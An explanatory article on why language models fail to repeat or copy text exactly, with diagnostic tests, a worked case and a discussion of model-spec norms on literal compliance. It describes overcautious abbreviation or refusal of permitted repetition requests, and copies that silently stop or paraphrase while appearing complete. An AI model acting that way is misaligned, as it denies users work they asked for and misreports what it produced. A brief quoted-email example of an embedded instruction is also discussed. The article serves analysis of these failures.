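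When the text is a repeated line, the tester can measure how the probabilities change from one repetition to the next. Self-reinforcement should make the words of the line more probable each time. If their lead over other words shrinks instead, something in the weights is counteracting the repetition. If the model is losing count, the words should keep a large lead, and the uncertainty should appear at the end of each line, where the model has to start a new line or finish.

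Small uncertainties at the line ends add up. If sampling has a 2% chance of drawing the end marker after each line, it produces all fifty lines only about 37% of the time.

Outside researchers cannot run this test properly on several leading commercial models. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request supplies the beginning of the answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 models do not provide token probabilities while reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra cannot run without reasoning. A tester could paste the partial copy into the prompt and ask the model to continue, but that is a different task, and the model might start again from the beginning.

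### Giving a reason

The last test compares the same request with and without a stated reason. For example, the teacher might add, "I am printing this as a handwriting worksheet." The meaning of this sentence does not affect a penalty, and the sentence should not help the model keep its place. But it could change the result if the model had learned to treat fifty identical lines as useless output, or had mistaken the request for an attempt to extract training data.

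The reason should not repeat the instruction, because a reason such as "I need all fifty lines written out" also makes the request clearer. The tester also needs a control with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "I teach in a school near the river." Zhang and colleagues found in *When Copying Is Hard* that merely rewording an instruction can change how well a model copies, so a difference in copying between two prompts may not be due to the reason.

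If giving the model a reason helps and giving it an irrelevant sentence does not, the model can produce the text, and the failure depends on how it interprets the request. An aversion to boilerplate or an overcautious policy could explain this. If the model originally abbreviated the text, that would suggest the aversion, while a refusal would suggest the policy.

### A worked case

Suppose a school runs an open model on its own vLLM server with greedy decoding, and a teacher asks it to write "I will not talk in class" fifty times. The model instead writes "I will not speak in class" on 31 lines, and the answer ends normally.

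The answer contains two errors, a wrong word and an early stop. The tester checks the settings first and finds that the server loaded a repetition penalty of 1.2 from the model's file. In the first line, "talk" ranked highest before the penalty and "speak" ranked highest after it, so the penalty caused the wrong word.

The tester sends the request again with the penalty set to 1.0. Every line now has the right wording, but the answer still stops after 31 lines, so the penalty, like the stop strings and the length limit, is not causing the early stop. When the tester asks for 100 lines, the model writes 58. This rules out a fixed stopping point and suggests that the model is miscounting.

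Next, the tester supplies correct partial answers of different lengths and reads the logits.

| Correct lines supplied | Lead of "talk" over its strongest rival in the next line | Lead of a new line over the end marker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 1.9 |
| 31 | 13.0 | −0.2 |

The lead of "talk" grows with each measurement, so the model shows no sign of an aversion to repeating the sentence. The lead of a new line over the end marker shrinks until the end marker overtakes it after line 31. Either an inaccurate count or a learned tendency to end repetitive answers early would produce this pattern. To distinguish between them, the tester asks for numbered lines. The model writes all fifty correctly, although the sentence is just as repetitive. Adding a reason to the original request makes no difference.

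The most likely explanation is that the penalty changed the word and the model miscounted the lines. If the tester had stopped after finding the penalty, they would have blamed it for both errors. To help with the count, the teacher can ask for numbered lines and then delete the numbers.

The results would have supported a trained aversion if, for example, the lead of "talk" had shrunk from line to line in this model but grown in its base version. If numbering the lines had also failed to help, loss of place would have been an unlikely explanation.

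### Published comparisons

No published study appears to have run all of these tests on the same failed copies. Chen and Wang came closest to the first test by comparing DRY on and off, but that comparison cannot detect an aversion in the weights.

Guo and colleagues compared repetitive and random strings of similar length, and Zhang and colleagues measured copy margins in *When Copying Is Hard*. Neither group compared a base model with its post-trained version to look for an aversion to repetition. *LIFEBench* compared base and post-trained models, but it measured how much they wrote on a new topic, not whether they copied a text exactly.

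There also appears to be no published test of whether giving a model a reason makes it more willing to repeat text. Researchers would learn the most about trained aversion by comparing versions of a model, which they could do with existing open models, without new training.

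## Whether a model should take a request for repetition literally

Even a model that copies perfectly has to work out whether the user wants an exact copy. Literal compliance means reproducing the text with the wording, order and count requested, and adding nothing. A teacher who asks for fifty lines almost certainly wants that. No model can comply literally with "repeat this forever". A user who asks for a copy of a contract containing a spelling mistake may or may not want the mistake kept.

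### The case for literal compliance

The user has authority over the form of the output, and doesn't have to explain why they want the same line fifty times. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the public document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave, includes this idea in its ranking of instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built the app, then the user's, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. If a preference for short or varied answers is only a guideline, a request for fifty lines overrides it.

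A developer's rules take priority over a user's request for repetition. If a school's app limits answers to under 100 words and a teacher asks for a six-word line fifty times, the model should tell the teacher that it can't write all 300 words.

People also say "exactly" loosely. Someone who asks "What exactly does the landlord's letter say?" usually wants an accurate account of the letter, and would be annoyed to get the whole text back. This is a reason for the model to read the request carefully, but the user still decides whether text should be repeated. A request like "Write this sentence fifty times" leaves little room for a loose reading.

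Exactness also matters for reasons that are often missing from the prompt. A programmer may need a string copied with its double space because that string triggers a bug. A lawyer may be quoting a clause that the other side will compare with the original. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI noted that some developers feed a model's output to another program, which typically requires a precise format. When a request comes through an app, the model can't determine whether a person will read its answer.

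However, a model sometimes detects an error in the source that the user has missed and the source's owner would want fixed. An exact copy repeats that error. This objection to literal copying is strongest when the right correction is obvious and nobody relies on the original wording. Even then, the model can copy the text exactly and mention the error separately, so the owner can decide what to do about it.

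The last argument for taking the request literally is that an altered copy usually does more harm than unwanted repetition, because the repetition is easier to notice. A user who wanted three lines and got fifty can delete the rest in seconds, but a user may sign a copied contract without noticing that one word has changed.

Suppose q is the probability that the user wants the exact text, A is the harm of altering it when they do, and D is the harm of copying it literally when they don't. Literal compliance then does less expected harm when

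q × A > (1 − q) × D, or q > D / (A + D)

If an unwanted alteration is 20 times as harmful as an unwanted literal copy, the model should copy literally whenever q, the probability that the user wants a literal copy, is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, q has to be above 50%. The factor of 20 is an illustration. The real ratio could easily be higher for contracts, code and keys, and it could be below 1 for a casual request about a landlord's letter.

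The objection is that long mechanical output wastes money. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, models were supposed to keep side effects small, and the side effects of generating text included the user's time and money. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a feed that collects the company's announcements, OpenAI charges programmers $5 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Terra, a model from October 2026. The table applies that price to several requests, counting seven tokens per line and 300 per letter.

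| Request | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One line fifty times | 350 | 0.2 cents |
| One line five hundred times | 3,500 | 1.8 cents |
| A form letter for forty recipients | 12,000 | 6 cents |
| One line five million times | 35 million | $175 |

A model ten times as expensive would still write the five hundred lines for under 20 cents, which is less than the value of the minute a user would spend complaining about an abbreviated answer. The objection is therefore weak for ordinary requests but decisive for absurdly long ones, where the model should check before it starts or use another method.

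Taking a request literally is therefore a sensible default when it specifies the text, but the model should depart from this when there is good evidence that the user meant something looser, or when complying literally would take an extreme amount of resources.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI released a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI writes that a model that "follows instructions only literally" fails in cases its users did not fully anticipate, and that one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. The model should raise considerations the user may have overlooked but leave the choice to the user, even when it expects the user to change their mind.

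If the model shortened the teacher's list because fifty lines seemed pointless, it would show the second failing, since it would be guessing what the teacher would accept instead of asking. Under the new text, it could mention that a spreadsheet can fill fifty rows in a moment, as long as it still gave the teacher the fifty lines.

OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive", but it wants this judgement for situations that "their instructions don't explicitly address". A request that gives the sentence and the number of repetitions is explicit about both, so this passage doesn't support reading it loosely.

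The new version also covers memory and earlier conversations. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should adjust to what it has learned about the user without overriding the details of a request. A saved preference for brief answers is therefore no reason to cut a requested list of fifty lines to five. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. If a general preference for variety counts as style, users should now find it easier to override.

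Product changes may work against the new Spec's rule that details of the request come first. Releasebot notes that on the day OpenAI published the Spec, it also changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give more concise answers to people on the Free and Go plans and to those who don't sign in. There is no evidence that this update made the model abbreviate requested text. KIberblick also quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

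Under the February 2025 version of the Spec, models should comply with requests to transform text that users supply, for example by translating or paraphrasing it, even when the content is sensitive. The same reasoning should cover verbatim copying, which adds less to the text than translation does. Under the October 2025 version, quoted text also has no authority over the model unless someone with authority grants it. If a user asks for a copy of an email that ends "Please summarise this thread and reply to everyone", the model should therefore reproduce that sentence and not obey it.

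OpenAI's norms on incomplete results are fairly clear. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec required a model that could not fulfil an instruction to say so explicitly and then follow the remaining instructions. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In the October 2026 version, honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and does and where it is uncertain, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Three lines and an ellipsis at least show the user that something is missing, unlike a copy that silently stops at line 31 or a paraphrase that looks like a copy.

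In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) similarly ask Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should look for "the most plausible interpretation" of what the people it works for want (quoted in Dataconomy), and weigh their immediate desires together with their longer-term well-being. The most plausible interpretation of the teacher's request is the literal one.

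The constitution relies less on fixed rules. Anthropic argues that rules can work badly in unforeseen situations or when a model follows them too rigidly, and that broad principles generalise better. It also acknowledges that rules can make a model's actions more "predictable, transparent, and testable". Those advantages are unusually large for copying, because a user can predict what a literal copy will contain and a program can check it character by character. It is harder to check whether a model correctly judged which words of a contract mattered.

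These norms are general, so applying them to repetition takes some inference. OpenAI does test models on strict output forms. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test that a model passes only if its whole answer is a single haiku. A comparable test for repetition would accept fifty identical lines and nothing else.

### Hard examples

Mowshowitz criticises many of the new Spec's examples for having obvious answers, which makes them little help in difficult cases. Requests for repetition include several such cases.

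When a user asks for one line repeated five hundred times, the model should write all five hundred lines. The request is unusual, but the output costs less than two cents, and people have ordinary reasons for wanting it, such as filling a test file or checking how a page prints. It is less clear whether the model should add a sentence suggesting a quicker method. In a chat window, the suggestion does no harm if it is clearly separate from the lines, but if a program will read the output, the suggestion becomes line 501 and spoils the file.

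A user may ask for an exact copy of a litany in which the congregation answers "Pray for us" after each of sixty names. If the leaflet prints the response once, followed by "repeated after each name", the copy should keep that note. Writing out the response sixty times would be more useful to a reader who doesn't know the custom, but it would change the source as much as an abbreviation would. If the leaflet prints all sixty responses, the copy should too. The user's purpose matters more when there is no source to copy. If a choir asks for the words of its own new song on one sheet, "with the refrain every time", the model should write out the refrain each time.

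Suppose a user asks a model to repeat a contract clause that requires payment "within thirty (13) days". One of the numbers must be wrong, but the model can't tell which from the clause alone. Changing 13 to 30 is the more likely correction, but doing so silently in a signed contract removes evidence that could matter in a dispute over the deadline. The model should copy the clause unchanged and point out the mismatch below it. Correcting a misspelling such as "Tennant" is safer, and the owner of a draft would probably want it. But the model may not know whether the contract is a draft, and keeping the original spelling with a note causes the owner little trouble either way.

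Suppose a user asks a model to copy a transcript in which a witness says "I, I, I didn't see the, the car." The model should keep the repeats because they are part of the record. A journalist would usually take them out, but a court reporter needs every "I", and so does a speech therapist counting hesitations. Speech-recognition software can also get stuck in a loop, so a transcript may contain the same sentence thirty times although the speaker said it once. The model can't be sure from the text whether the speaker or the software produced the repeats, though a software fault is much more likely with thirty perfect repeats of a long sentence than with three repeats of "I". Even then, the model should copy the repeats and flag the passage, because the user may want the transcript in order to report the fault.

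Suppose a user asks for forty letters that differ only in the recipient's name. A model could fail by giving one template and a list of names, which leaves the user to assemble the letters, or by varying the wording to make each letter feel personal. If the letters notify employees of a change to their pensions, and six have "will" where the others have "may", the employer has made different promises to different people. The model should keep the text identical, and the safest method is to write the letter once and have a program insert the names.

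No answer can satisfy the request "Repeat this forever", since every answer ends. The rule in the October 2025 Spec about instructions beyond a model's capabilities fits here. The model should say that it can't continue forever and follow the part of the request it can. It can still copy the wording, so each repetition should be exact. The sensible number of repetitions depends on the purpose. Someone joking needs a few lines, and someone testing a scrolling display may need a few hundred or a short program that loops until they stop it. Filling 100,000 tokens would cost about 50 cents at Terra's price and help nobody. A developer's security limits on endless repetition may also cut the answer short.

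Only the last case rules out literal compliance. In the others, the model gives the user the text they asked for and puts any doubt in a note or a question. The note has to stay separate from the copied text, though, and the model needs some idea of where its answer will be used to know whether that is possible.

### Cues that the user wants exact text

A model has to infer from the request and its context whether the user wants literal repetition. Several features of a request suggest that the user does, but none is fully reliable.

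| Cue | Why it suggests an exact copy | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "Verbatim", "exactly" or "word for word" | The user names exactness as a requirement | People also use these words for emphasis, as in "What exactly did she say?" |
| Quotation marks | They separate the text to copy from the instruction | They can also mark a title, an example or an ironic phrase |
| A stated count | The user has specified how much repetition they want | Some counts are figures of speech, as in "Tell him a thousand times no" |
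| Output meant for a program | Software may reject any change | The program's format may require changes to the text |

Each cue also leaves details open when the user does want a copy. In transcription, a "full verbatim" transcript keeps false starts and a "clean verbatim" one omits them, so a user who asks for a verbatim transcript of an interview may want either. The word is much less ambiguous when the user wants a copy of an existing document.

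American writers usually put a full stop inside the closing quotation mark even when it belongs to the surrounding sentence. If the teacher writes 'Fifty times, please, "I will not talk in class."', the full stop may be part of the line or may just end the teacher's sentence. Scoring by exact match allows only one of these readings, so a model that picks the other gets every line wrong. The teacher probably won't mind either choice, provided that all fifty lines have the same punctuation.

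Counts can be off by one for a similar reason. "Repeat this line three times" could mean three lines in total or the original plus three more. The first reading is more common when the model's answer will stand alone, but the second is plausible if the user is adding to a page that already contains the line.

When a model copies text for a program to read, it may have to change some characters to preserve the text. JSON, the data format in the contract tests by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't allow a raw line break inside a piece of text. The model has to write a backslash and the letter n instead, and put a backslash before every quotation mark. If it kept the original characters, the program couldn't read the file. With these changes, the program recovers the exact original.

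A model should be similarly careful with cues that point away from repetition. A user who asks for "something like" a quoted sentence wants a variation. A user who writes "and so on" may want the pattern continued in full or may be happy with an abbreviation. A long history of asking for short answers is weak evidence of what a user wants when they give an explicit count.

Comparing the harms of an altered copy and an unnecessary literal one helps decide how much evidence the model needs. If the altered copy would be far more harmful, a single cue that the user wants a literal copy should usually be enough. If the harms are about equal, the model can use the likelier reading. Asking is best when the text is very long and the cues conflict, but not when a teacher requests fifty lines. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI told models to avoid unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions, and the teacher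 would take longer to answer one about whether all fifty lines are wanted than the model would take to write them.

### Recognising the request and being able to fulfil it

A model may understand that the user wants fifty identical lines and still write 31, a failure that better interpretation wouldn't fix. A tester can distinguish this from a misreading by first asking the model to describe the output the user wants. If it answers "the same sentence on fifty lines, with nothing else", it has understood the request, and a short or altered list needs another explanation. If it answers "a few examples of the sentence", it has misread the request. The model is better able to answer this question than to explain why a copy failed, because the answer depends on the prompt, which is in its context.

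Training on requests with different meanings, for example with rewards that penalise repetition only when nobody asked for it, could help a model recognise when repetition is wanted. It would not necessarily help the model keep its place in a long text.

A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, has about a six in a million chance of writing forty letters of 300 tokens each without a mistake. To have a 90% chance, it could make only about one error per 114,000 tokens. Errors probably aren't independent, and later letters may copy a mistake from earlier ones, but the calculation shows why a model that expects to copy badly shouldn't rely on typing everything out when it has several better options.

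The model can use a tool, such as a program that prints the teacher's sentence fifty times. The program takes about 20 tokens to write instead of 350, and it counts the lines. For the forty letters, the model has to write the text only once, so at the same error rate it has a 74% chance of making no mistakes. Any mistake it does make appears in every letter, so the user can find it by reading one letter closely.

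Having a program produce the text works only if its output goes straight to the user. In some apps the tool sends its output back to the model, which then has to type it into the answer, so the original problems recur. Developers also can't assume that a model with tools will use them. In the delegated editing tests by Laban and colleagues, models with access to code tended to write the files out themselves.

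A model can point to the source instead of copying it. In a citation feature, software divides a document into labeled passages. The model writes only a label, and the software inserts the original text. Anthropic added such a feature, called Citations, to its programming interface in January 2025. By default, it divides documents into sentences. Because the quoted text comes from the document, a repetition penalty or copying error can't change its wording. The model can still pick the wrong passage. If a contract has nearly identical clauses on pages 4 and 40, the model could cite the first when the user needs the second, and the quotation would look correct. Citations are also less suited to the teacher's list, which has no source document to point to.

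File-editing tools apply the same idea to changes. The model names the passage it wants to replace and gives the new version, and the software leaves the rest of the file alone. To correct "Tennant" in a forty-page lease, the model writes a dozen words instead of the whole lease. It must copy the old passage accurately, because the software searches for it. But if it gets a character wrong, the edit fails with an error message, whereas the same slip in a retyped lease would go unnoticed. Repetitive files are harder to edit this way too, since the passage may occur in several places. A well-designed tool rejects such an edit until the model includes enough surrounding text to identify one place.

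Decoding that ties the output to the source, like Zhang and colleagues' CopyGen, has a similar effect without a separate tool. But an operator has to install it, so a model cannot choose to use it.

When none of these is available, the model can specify where its answer departs from the source. A note such as "Lines 32 to 50 are missing" lets the user finish the job, whereas "This copy may contain errors" applies to every copy and doesn't show where to look. The specific note is harder to produce because a model that has lost its place may not detect that it skipped a clause.

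If a copy is likely to exceed the length limit, the model should warn the user at the start and offer to send the text in parts, because a warning at the end would be cut off. When the output goes to a program, a warning inside the text would itself be an error, so the developer has to provide a separate field for it. Otherwise the model can't report that a copy is incomplete without corrupting the correct part.
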